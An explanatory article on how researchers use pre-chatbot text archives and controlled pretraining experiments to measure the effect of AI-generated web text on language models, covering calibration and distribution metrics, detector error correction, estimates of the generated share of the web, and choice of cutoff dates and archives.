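# Clean corpora and controlled pretraining as controls for AI-generated text in training data

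## What has to be separated, and why generated text makes it hard

Clean corpora and controlled pretraining are methods for finding out how much of a language model's behaviour comes from text that earlier language models wrote. A clean corpus is a body of text from before such writing was common. Controlled pretraining means training several models that differ only in their data, so that any difference in their behaviour can be attributed to the data. Researchers need these methods because developers take most of their training text from the web, where, by one estimate, about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026).

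### Base models and the predictor claim

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs a model over billions or trillions of tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This procedure minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The result is a base model. Most people instead use chat models, which developers make from base models by further training on instructions, sample conversations and rewards (post-training).

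According to one account, base models are only predictors of their training text. Given any opening, a base model's probabilities approximate how such openings continue in the corpus. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds on this account in its "persona selection model". According to this view, pretraining produces a predictive model that can simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data, and post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

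Two observations seem to count against the account of a base model as a predictor of its training text. A base model sometimes replies like a chatbot and even refuses harmful requests, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Its probabilities also sometimes differ from the frequencies in human writing. Either observation could mean that the architecture or the training objective has produced something other than a predictor, or that the model predicts its corpus very well and chatbots wrote part of that corpus.

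### Calibration and distributional fidelity

Two measures are commonly used to determine whether a model "misreports how often things occur", and they assess different things.

Calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, then among all the questions on which it has 70 percent confidence it gets 70 percent right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort n answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of answers n_m:

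ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 70 percent confidence and gets 60 percent of them right, then answers 40 more at 90 percent confidence and gets 90 percent right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect base models to do well on this measure. If a model had 70 percent confidence but only 60 percent accuracy on some recognisable set of questions, taking some probability away from its top answer on those questions would lower the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, and they assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes the easy improvements. Their experiments mostly fit this account. Across more than 650 evaluations, on models from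 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. A model that had gone through direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, was not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering. Anyone looking for contamination has to allow for that last result, because a change of prompt alone was enough to spoil a base model's calibration.

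Training minimises the loss on the training corpus, so we should expect calibration only on text like that corpus, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Distributional fidelity is agreement between the spread of a model's outputs and the spread found in human text. It applies where no answer is right, as when someone asks for a random number or an opinion. Two formulas serve, with P for the human distribution and Q for the model's:

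TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the extra log loss from predicting with Q when the truth is P. KL is closer to what training minimises, but it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people write.

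Whichever formula one picks, the result depends mostly on the reference distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities that open-weight models give to each integer when prompted for a random one, summing over token sequences instead of drawing samples. For the range 1 to 10, the median distance from the uniform distribution was 0.190 for base models and 0.736 for instruction-tuned ones. People do not choose uniformly either. Ansari cites a survey by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When that survey is pooled with three earlier ones, 28.4 percent of 1,770 respondents chose 7. A distribution with 28.4 percent on one of ten answers is at least 0.184 from uniform, however the rest is divided. The distance from uniform therefore cannot show whether a base model at 0.190 matches people closely or badly.

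The same caution applies to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), which measured how far models' outputs were from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. The three base models averaged a distance of about 0.20 over five targets, and the tuned versions averaged 0.34 to 0.54. This is good evidence about the effects of post-training. It is weaker evidence about the predictor claim, which is that a model produces continuations like those in its corpus, not that it follows a stated distribution.

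### What a perfect predictor learns from a mixed corpus

Take one context c, meaning the text up to some point, and consider every place in the corpus where a context of that kind occurs. In some of these places a person wrote what follows. In the others a language model did. Let e_c be the fraction of the second sort, the generated share for that context. The continuations in the corpus then have the distribution

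Q_c = (1 − e_c) · P_human + e_c · P_generated

A model that assigns the distribution M in this context pays an average loss of

−Σ_y Q_c(y) · log M(y) = H(Q_c) + KL(Q_c ‖ M)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the corpus distribution, which does not depend on M. The second is never negative and is zero only when M equals Q_c. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture, and the objective does not favour the human part.

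Suppose, for illustration, that people asked to write down a random number from 1 to 10 write 7 in 30 percent of cases, and that generated text has 7 in 90 percent. If 10 percent of the training data is generated, a model that predicts the data perfectly will give 7 in 36 percent of cases (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90). If 80 percent is generated, it will give 7 in 78 percent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90). A researcher who knew only the human figure would then see the model giving 7 more than twice as often as people do, and might wrongly conclude that it was doing more than predicting its training data.

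The round numbers are plausible. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an integer from 1 to 10 in 200 calls, it answered 7 in 97 percent of them. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports about 80 percent for GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that chat-style models with 70 billion parameters still favor 7, while the base models they were trained from come much closer to uniform.

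A generated share of 80 percent may look extravagant when the whole web stands nearer a quarter, and a filtered corpus perhaps lower. It is plausible because the share that counts is the share for the context. Let e be the generated share of the whole corpus, and let the context occur k times as often in generated text as in the same quantity of human text. Then

e_c = k·e / (k·e + 1 − e)

If k is 400 and only 1 percent of a corpus is generated, 80 percent of the text in that context is generated. Prompts in chat format, with one turn labelled for a user and the next for an assistant, probably have a large k, because people rarely wrote in that form before chatbots did. Researchers also usually use this format to question base models. Anthropic says the model then simulates what an "Assistant" character would say. If most of the Assistants in the corpus are chatbots, a good predictor will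 sound like a chatbot.

Several things follow for anyone reading a test result.

A model's output alone does not reveal its cause. A model that answers 7 in 36 percent of cases may have learned from data with 10 percent contamination, from purely human text in which 7 makes up 36 percent of answers, or imperfectly from human text in which it makes up 30 percent. Matching the human figure does not prove that the data was clean either, because contamination can raise a probability while poor learning pulls it back toward uniform. Of Ansari's 16 base models, 11 gave 7 the highest probability among the numbers from 1 to 10. All 16 belong to model lines released after ChatGPT, so their training data may include chatbot text. People and chatbots both favour 7, so either kind of text would teach this preference.

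In the mixture, the probability of any answer must lie between its probability in human text and its probability in generated text. In the invented example, a well-trained model that answered 7 in 20 percent of cases, or in 97 percent, would be strong evidence against the predictor claim. Using this bound requires knowing both probabilities, and P_generated is itself a blend of many systems. Asked for an integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78 percent of Jang and colleagues' calls, while the most common answers from five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

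P_human describes what people write in a given context in the corpus, which can differ from how they answer a survey. Web pages about random numbers, for example, contain jokes, code, lottery results and articles on why everybody picks 7. This difference alone could make a model's answers depart from survey results, and training on a clean corpus would not remove it.

Calibration tests have the same problem. The model that gives 7 a probability of 36 percent is perfectly calibrated on fresh text from its own contaminated corpus, but that probability is six points too high for human text. A calibration test can provide evidence about contamination only if humans wrote its reference text, so a clean archive is useful here too.

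### Three things that go by similar names

Generated text enters a pretraining corpus by two routes. Contamination here means generated text that gets in without the developer intending it, as when a crawler collects a page that a chatbot wrote. Deliberate synthetic data is generated text that the developer adds on purpose. A perfect predictor treats the two alike, since the derivation above does not depend on why a sentence is in the corpus. The distinction still matters because the two need different remedies, and filtering out contaminated web pages does not remove text that the developer chose to include.

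Deliberate synthetic data can directly target the behaviour in question. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a language model follows a written constitution to write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents. The researchers insert these reflections into the documents, each after a marker that announces the assistant, and train on both together. A base model trained on such a corpus could sound like an assistant even without contamination. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies a plainer kind of synthetic data, web text rephrased into structured documents such as tutorials.

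That study also contains a "contamination audit", which checks whether questions from benchmark tests have slipped into the training data. The auditors flagged any document that shared a run of ten tokens or words with a test item. In their worst configuration, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057 percent. Language models had generated all ten million documents, so the collection is wholly synthetic yet almost free of contamination in the usual benchmark sense. A corpus that its developer advertises as "decontaminated" has normally passed this kind of check, which doesn't show whether the corpus contains generated text.

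Research on leaked test questions offers an experimental design to follow. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test, and measured how much each number of copies raised the score. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Measurements in small models may therefore understate the effect in large ones.

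### What else changes with the calendar

Comparing a base model from before ChatGPT with one from after it is not enough to identify contamination, because much else changed in between.

Architectures and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) changed. Models also grew and were trained on more tokens, so a newer model may simply have learned its corpus more exactly.

Filtering changed too, and it can have much the same effect as contamination. Suppose that of 100 human replies to a request, 10 decline and 90 comply. A safety filter that deletes 80 of the compliant replies raises the share that decline from 10 percent to 50, even though humans wrote all the remaining text. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' work pointed to filtering and generated data in the training of models labeled "base models". Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining data to remove unwanted or unsafe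 utterances, and Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to produce pretraining data and had mixed in instruction examples.

The least visible change is in subject matter. People now write a great deal about chatbots, and a journalist's description of how ChatGPT talks can teach a model about chatbots even if the article contains no generated text. A new corpus would differ from an old one in this way even if nobody had published a chatbot's output.

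Ansari declines to report any effect of model size because parameter count is confounded with tokenizer, corpus, architecture and post-training recipe. The figures support that caution. For the range 1 to 30, the base model OLMo-2-7B lies 0.063 from uniform and Qwen3-8B lies 0.475. Qwen's developers use synthetic data, but this is not an obvious explanation for the gap, because the distance also varies widely within their Qwen2.5 series, from 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.360 and 0.498 for two smaller models. Researchers comparing two developers or two years have to account for whatever causes that variation before they can attribute a difference to contamination.

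### The quantity to estimate, and four ways to approach it

What one wants to know is how much a test score changes when the generated share changes and nothing else does. Call the score S: it might be the total variation distance from human answers, the expected calibration error on human text, or the fraction of replies that read like a chatbot's. For two generated shares e₀ and e₁ the quantity is

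Δ = E[S | share set to e₁, all else fixed] − E[S | share set to e₀, all else fixed]

E stands for the average over repeated training runs, because two runs on identical data with different random starting weights give somewhat different models. "Set to" means that someone has fixed the share in the corpus. This matters because existing corpora with different shares usually differ in other ways too.

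Adding generated text with "all else fixed" can mean two things. If a researcher adds a billion generated tokens and keeps the total constant, a billion human tokens have to be removed, and the score may change because of that removal. If all the human tokens stay, the corpus grows and the model trains for longer. Both experiments are legitimate, but they estimate different effects, so a researcher reporting Δ has to specify which one it means. The researcher should also name the generator, because text from different generators teaches different habits, such as overusing the number 42 or the number 73.

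The derivation also gives advice about doses. Staying with the invented example, and with a context 400 times as common in generated text as in human text, the best prediction for 7 moves like this:

| Generated share of the corpus | Generated share for the context | Best prediction for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 47% |
| 1% | 80% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 98% | 89% |

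Nearly all of the change in the response happens below 1 percent generated text. An experimenter who compared corpora with 5 and 10 percent would find a difference of about two points and could wrongly conclude that generated text hardly matters. An experimenter whose "clean" corpus still held 0.1 percent would measure 47 percent and mistake it for the human baseline. For prompts in ordinary prose, where k is close to 1, the response is a straight line, and doses of 5 and 10 percent give 33 and 36 percent.

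Researchers have four designs for getting at Δ, and the designs differ in what they hold fixed.

- A cutoff comparison gives the same prompts to released base models whose training text ends at different dates, and holds fixed the prompts, the scoring and whatever else the researcher can match by choosing among existing models, such as parameter count.
- A corpus search looks through a corpus whose full text is open to inspection for passages that could have taught a particular behaviour, and holds fixed the model and its data, because it examines one model together with the text that produced it.
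- Matched training by date means training new models on web text from different years with the same architecture, tokenizer, size, token count and filtering, which leaves subject matter and contamination to vary together.
- An injection experiment adds known amounts of generated text to a corpus and a filtering experiment takes out text that appears to be generated, and both hold fixed the architecture, the training settings, the token count and the period from which the human text comes.

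## Deciding which date counts as clean, and how much generated text came after it

All four designs need text or models from before chatbots were common, so the researcher has to pick a cutoff date. An earlier date keeps out more generated text, but it also leaves less text to use, and the topics of that text differ more from those of a current corpus.

### Machine-made text before chatbots

No cutoff date limits a web corpus to text written by people. Translation programs, spam generators that swap words in a template, and bots that turn database entries into articles were all in use before large language models. Lsjbot, one of these bots, wrote millions of articles for the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia.

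In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) found machine-generated text in C4, which Google built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that crawls the public web about once a month and publishes each crawl as a snapshot. Google Patents contributed more text to C4 than any other site. Some of its patents came from offices that take filings in other languages, and software had translated them into English. Software had also extracted the text of some older patents from scanned pages, with errors.

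For a control aimed at chatbot text, this older generated text is mostly harmless. It doesn't contain offers of help or refusals, and since newer corpora include it too, much of its effect should cancel when a researcher compares old and new corpora. It causes more trouble in tests of distributional fidelity. If a template prints the same number on ten thousand pages, a base model learns from ten thousand copies that don't reflect ten thousand separate human choices. An old archive can therefore support the claim that its text predates chatbots, but not that people wrote all of it.

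### The candidate dates

Visokay and colleagues set the cutoff at the end of 2021 because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, from which ChatGPT was developed, came into use in 2022. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) sets it at March 2022. Others use ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, including the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite.

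Using the later date adds most of a year of text, and surveys show no sign that generated text was more common in that year than in the year before. A detector flagged 1.09 and 1.04 percent of the .com pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled from the two halves of 2021, and 1.08 and 1.07 percent of those from the two halves of 2022. The share rose to 1.63 percent in the first half of 2023.

Still, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would not be visible in those figures, and in the invented random-number example, 0.1 percent of generated text raised the best prediction for 7 from 30 to 47 percent. The kind of generated text also matters. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained to follow instructions the default for its paying developers. The text those developers generated with these models and published in 2022 is closer to chatbot prose than anything GPT-3 generated in 2020.

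A stricter cutoff could be the beginning of 2019, before OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 (GPT-3 followed in 2020). Visokay and colleagues accept that some text from both models reached the web before 2022, but consider the amount negligible. The original GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also base models, so their output mostly doesn't read like an assistant's. Excluding it would do little to explain why a newer base model sounds like a chatbot, and would remove three years of text, including nearly everything people wrote about the pandemic. The earlier date is worth that loss when a researcher needs to claim that no language model contributed at all, for instance to test whether a preference for 7 can come from older text alone.

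The end of 2021 is the best default cutoff. November 2022 is good enough when the control needs a lot of text and the prompts are ordinary prose, because 0.1% generated text hardly changes the prediction for such prompts.

The cutoff date a researcher picks should apply to the day a crawler captured the page. The site's owner supplies the publication date and may have rewritten the page since. Most pages don't state a publication date at all. Pew Research Center found a date field in the code of only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in each snapshot.

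### Correcting a detector's count

Estimates of how much generated text came later rest on detectors, which are programs that score a text for signs of a language model and flag it above some cut-off. Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of generated texts that it flags. Specificity is the fraction of human texts that it leaves alone, so that 1 − specificity is its false-positive rate. If θ is the true share of generated pages, then

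flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector flags 10 percent of pages and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the true share of generated pages is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 9.1 percent. In a thousand pages, the detector correctly flags 73 of the 91 generated ones and wrongly flags 27 of the 909 human ones. The flagged share is close to the true share here only because the 18 generated pages it misses happen to offset most of the 27 false positives.

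When generated text is rare, most of a detector's errors are false positives, because nearly all the pages are human-written and even a low false-positive rate produces many flags. That rate also varies with the type of page. Visokay and colleagues set their cut-offs so that each detector flagged 1 percent of human text in standard test collections. On English-only web pages from before 2022, their main detector then flagged 4.5 percent. On pages that mix English with another language, it flagged 28.5 percent. The false positives clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

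In the worked case, a specificity of 0.99 from a test collection would give a true share of 11.4 percent, and the 0.955 measured on English web pages would give 7.3 percent. With the bilingual figure, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible and usually means that the specificity comes from the wrong kind of page.

### The largest estimate of the web as a whole

Visokay and colleagues therefore measured false positives on old snapshots of the same web they wanted to study. They used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. Within each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain highly when many well-linked sites link to it. They sampled domains from every tier, then drew pages at random within each domain. Dropping pages with under 500 characters of main text left 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains.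 They weighted these pages so that each kind counted in proportion to its share of the snapshot.

The researchers ran two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram, which scored every page, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-3B) that its developer trained further on labelled human, AI-edited and fully generated text. Binoculars, which scored only pages containing English, needs no labelled examples. It compares how unlikely a text is under one language model with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first. The researchers measured false-positive rates on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, separately by language, domain type, link tier and length. They measured sensitivity on collections of labelled generated text, but left out the collection on which Open Pangram had trained because its near-perfect score there would have lowered the final estimate by roughly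 a fifth.

A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the generated share together, and allowed each error rate to shift once after 2021. It estimated that 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained generated or AI-edited text (95 percent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 a year from then to January 2025, and by 8.1 a year after that. Subtracting this growth from the August 2026 figure gives about 11 percent for January 2025 and 2 percent for February 2023.

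The average hides large differences between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of domains | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
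| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Most of these gaps remained when the researchers gave every group the same mix of the other characteristics. The two least-linked tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79 percent of the overall rise. The source of a page can matter more than its year. For example, the estimate for .gov pages in August 2026 is lower than the 7.0 percent for .com pages in early 2024.

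The interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent understates the real uncertainty. In practice the result depends on one detector, Open Pangram, because Binoculars did hardly better than chance on old web pages and flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The result also depends on how the model allows error rates to change after 2021. Variants that allowed one shift gave between 22.3 and 24.2 percent, while a variant with no shift gave 27.7 percent and fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let the specificity keep drifting from one snapshot to the next, and the estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not distinguish this version from the single-shift version using the pilot data. Anyone quoting the figure of roughly a quarter should therefore state that it assumes the detector's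 behaviour on human pages changed once and then stayed constant.

### Pages are not training tokens

The 24 percent estimate for the August 2026 snapshot is the share of pages that are generated, which differs from the share of generated text in a corpus a developer trains on. The estimate counts a page once whether it has 100 words or 10,000, and whether a chatbot wrote all of it or only polished the owner's text. Long pages are more often generated than short ones, which would raise the generated share of tokens. Developers also discard most of what they crawl, and their filters may treat generated pages differently. A share of 24 percent would fall to about 14 if generated pages passed a filter half as often as human ones, and rise to about 39 if they passed twice as often because they are tidy and grammatical.

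Neither ratio was measured. Counts of ChatGPT-like phrases in FineWeb, a large filtered corpus, hint indirectly at how much generated text survives filtering, and a developer may also remove flagged pages. A researcher who needs the generated share of a particular corpus has to estimate it from the filtered corpus, weighting each document by its token count.

### Why other surveys report 10, 35 and 50 percent

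Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled addresses that the archive had first captured that month and took the oldest copy of each page. They then ran a commercial version of Pangram on the page's longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. They therefore counted only new pages, while Visokay and colleagues counted everything a crawler finds, including pages unchanged for fifteen years.

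| Survey | What it counts | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Old and new pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English-language pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% |

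Most of the spread in estimates comes from the difference between old and new pages. Within a single snapshot, Bestvater and colleagues get 10 percent for all pages and 35 percent for pages that give a date after ChatGPT's release. The 35 percent figure is close to that of Dolezal and colleagues, though the dated pages are a small and unrepresentative part of the web.

Graphite counted a still narrower set: 55,400 pages that had code marking them as articles, a stated publication date and at least 100 words. It classed an article as generated if most of its text was. Sites often add such code for search engines, so the sample probably leans toward publishers who want search traffic and have a reason to produce articles cheaply. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, whose false-positive rates on articles dated before December 2022 ran from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. With the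 generated share near one half, errors of that size hardly change the result. The detectors' miss rates, which averaged under 2 percent, are less reliable because Graphite measured them on articles it had generated itself with three current models and one standard prompt. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram missed 28 percent of fully generated English text in a collection covering many generators.

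Graphite's estimate of the generated share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the generated share of all pages is rising faster than before. If half of new articles are generated, the share of all pages keeps rising toward half as new pages accumulate, but a constant half would not make the rise speed up. Perhaps pages other than articles caught up, or owners began using chatbots to edit older pages, or the detectors' ability to recognise newer models changed.

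The disagreement between Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and used Open Pangram, but the first report that it flagged 10 percent of English-language pages and the second 33 percent of English-only pages. Part of the gap comes from excluding very short pages and from how each team extracted the text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent if they had counted all English-language captures without extracting the main text, which is still more than Bestvater and colleagues found.

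Different cut-offs for flagging a page probably explain some of the remaining gap between the surveys. Pew's cut-off flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, so Pew's seems to be stricter and must miss more generated pages. Pew did not correct for misses. Both teams find far less generated text on .edu and .gov than on .com, but Pew puts the share on those two domains at around 1 percent and the other team puts it at around 6 percent. Both surveys show the share rising and find it highest in the same places, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

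### The circularity of using old snapshots

Each of these teams that measured false positives assumed that people wrote the old pages. Their results are therefore not evidence that the old pages were clean, because any generated text the detector flagged in them was counted as detector error.

Unnoticed generated text in the old snapshots makes estimates of the generated share of the later web slightly too low, by roughly the share of old pages that were generated. For example, the specificity of 0.97 for the earlier detector, which flags 10 percent of new pages, might have been measured on old pages, of which it flagged 3 percent. If 1 percent of those old pages were generated, the detector's real false-positive rate is about 2.2 percent, and the corrected share of new pages that are generated is 10.0 percent instead of 9.1.

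Anyone who wants to train on the old snapshots needs to know whether that 1 percent is generated text or detector error, and answering this takes evidence that doesn't assume the old pages are clean. One approach is to see whether different detectors flag the same old pages. In their Wikipedia study, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged 156 and 96 articles, with 45 in common, where chance would give about 5. On articles from before March 2022, one detector flagged 39 and the other 31, with none in common. We would expect this pattern if the old flags were errors and many of the new ones were not.

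Visokay and colleagues made the same comparison on 1.77 million old pages containing English and also found no more agreement than chance. Both of their detectors flagged 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because the two detectors barely agree on recent web pages either.

Visokay and colleagues ran a better check with a stronger detector, the commercial model Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages, 670 chosen at random from each of the 30 old snapshots. Pangram 4 flagged two pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the 20,100, but neither of those two. On a collection of text known to be generated, Pangram 4 had missed only 4 percent of what Open Pangram caught, so if the 1,593 flags had been correct, Pangram 4 should have confirmed nearly all of them. Pew Research Center got a similar result when it compared Open Pangram with an earlier commercial model, which flagged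 almost nothing in the snapshots from before ChatGPT.

This also helps with an oddity in the main estimates. Visokay and colleagues' model puts the generated share in 2019 at between 0.8 and 4.9 percent, depending on the link tier, when GPT-2 was new and modern chatbots did not exist. The model itself is the most likely cause. It cannot return exactly zero, it assumes a starting share of about 1 percent for the reference group, and it counts flagged old text as generated when its false-positive rates don't account for the flags. Its estimate for December 2021 is still about 2 percent, so the rise of 21.7 percentage points since then is arguably safer to quote than the level of 23.6 percent.

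If Pangram 4 catches most generated text, two flags in 20,100 pages are compatible with a true share of up to about 0.04 percent. That assumption is reasonable for text resembling the output of ChatGPT and its successors, which detector developers concentrate on. It is less safe for GPT-2, whose output reads quite differently. If even GPT-2 text would spoil the control, a researcher has to rely on a date in early 2019 or before.

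## Finding and verifying an archive of low-background text

Once researchers have chosen a cutoff date, they need text that people wrote before it and that nobody has altered since. Many writers call this low-background text, after the low-background steel that physicists use around radiation detectors.

### The comparison with steel

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and some of what the gas carries stays in the metal. After the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the atmosphere carried radioactive particles that made new steel very slightly radioactive. This didn't matter for bridges, but sensitive detectors picked up radiation from their own casings. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* gives the example of SNOLAB, an underground laboratory whose experiments look for particle interactions that may happen once a year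 in a tonne of material. Builders of such instruments used steel made before 1945, some of it from German warships that their crews had sunk at Scapa Flow after the First World War.

People were applying the comparison to text within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), the blogger Matt Rickard noted in a June 2023 essay, "The Low-Background Steel of AI", that AI-generated text was making purely human data harder to find. In June 2025 the programmer John Graham-Cumming publicised a website, Low-background Steel, that points to collections from before AI-generated text was common. He wrote in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage that he was not "allergic" to AI content and wanted "to keep track of stuff that we know humans made".

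The comparison suits controls well in one respect, because a trace of contamination that most users would never notice can ruin a sensitive measurement, as 0.1 percent generated text did in the hypothetical random-number example.

The comparison with low-background steel fails in other respects. At its peak in the early 1960s, weapons testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of 2.4. By 2008, decades after most countries had stopped testing in the atmosphere, it added 0.005, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. The generated share of the web is still rising, and generated text doesn't decay, so the pages already online would stay as they are even if everyone stopped publishing chatbot text.

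Archived text also goes out of date, unlike steel from a 1910s warship, which shields a detector as well as it ever did. Text from 2021 contains nothing about later events and very little about chatbots.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a laboratory can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, but nobody can reliably test a single page of text, because detectors of generated text make too many errors. The evidence that an old page is clean therefore comes mostly from its history, meaning who captured it, when, and what has happened to the copy since.

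### How much text, and of what kind

In *Epochs of contamination*, Swan points out that science never needed much old steel, since the steel from one battleship was enough for many Geiger counters. How much old text a researcher needs depends on how they plan to use it.

Training a clean model takes the most text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens. The text should also cover roughly the same mix of sites and genres as the corpus it will be compared with, or differences in genre will affect the comparison.

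Supplying human reference frequencies for a test of distributional fidelity takes far less text, but it has to contain the right context. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people who write down a random number from 1 to 10 write 7, and the true figure is 30 percent. The number of independent cases needed to get within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / d²

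A margin of two percentage points requires about 2,000 cases. With 100 cases the margin is nine points, which is wider than the effect of 10 percent contamination in the earlier example. How to count duplicates depends on the question. The researcher should count each writer once to find out what people choose, but count every copy the model trained on to test whether it predicts its corpus.

Calibrating a detector requires human-written pages that are similar in kind to the pages it will later classify and that its developer didn't train it on. Old text can show how often the detector flags human writing, but not how much generated text it misses.

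### The main holdings

| Holding | Training a clean model | Human reference frequencies | Calibrating detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots to the end of 2021 | Best choice | Good where the context is common enough | Best choice for web pages |
| Wikipedia dump of August 2022 | Very small models, or part of a mix | Encyclopedic prose | Encyclopedia articles |
| Project Gutenberg | Small models of older prose | Usage of a century ago | Poor |
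| Arctic Code Vault | Code, if someone reads the film | Code | Code |
| wordfreq | No use | Single words | No use |

Old Common Crawl snapshots are the most useful source of low-background text. One snapshot can be enough, since Google's C4 came from a single snapshot and has roughly 156 billion tokens. Each record holds the page's original HTML and the time of capture, so a researcher can run old and new snapshots through the same extraction and filtering programs. A ready-made corpus from 2019 doesn't allow this, because its developer has already thrown away whatever its filters rejected.

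The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is larger, with more than a trillion pages according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026). But its director, Graham (2026), writes in *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* that it is built for human readers and uses rate limits and monitoring to stop bulk copying. It is better for checking the history of particular pages than for assembling a corpus.

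The August 2022 Wikipedia dump, one of the best-known holdings, dates from three months before ChatGPT but eight months after the default cutoff recommended here. A researcher who wants the earlier date can use Wikipedia's dumps of its full edit history, which record when the server saved each revision, to rebuild the encyclopedia as it stood on any day. The rebuilt version will lack pages that editors have since deleted, and the researcher has to restore the old versions of shared templates as well as the articles. At a few billion words, English Wikipedia is too small to train a billion-parameter model by the rule above.

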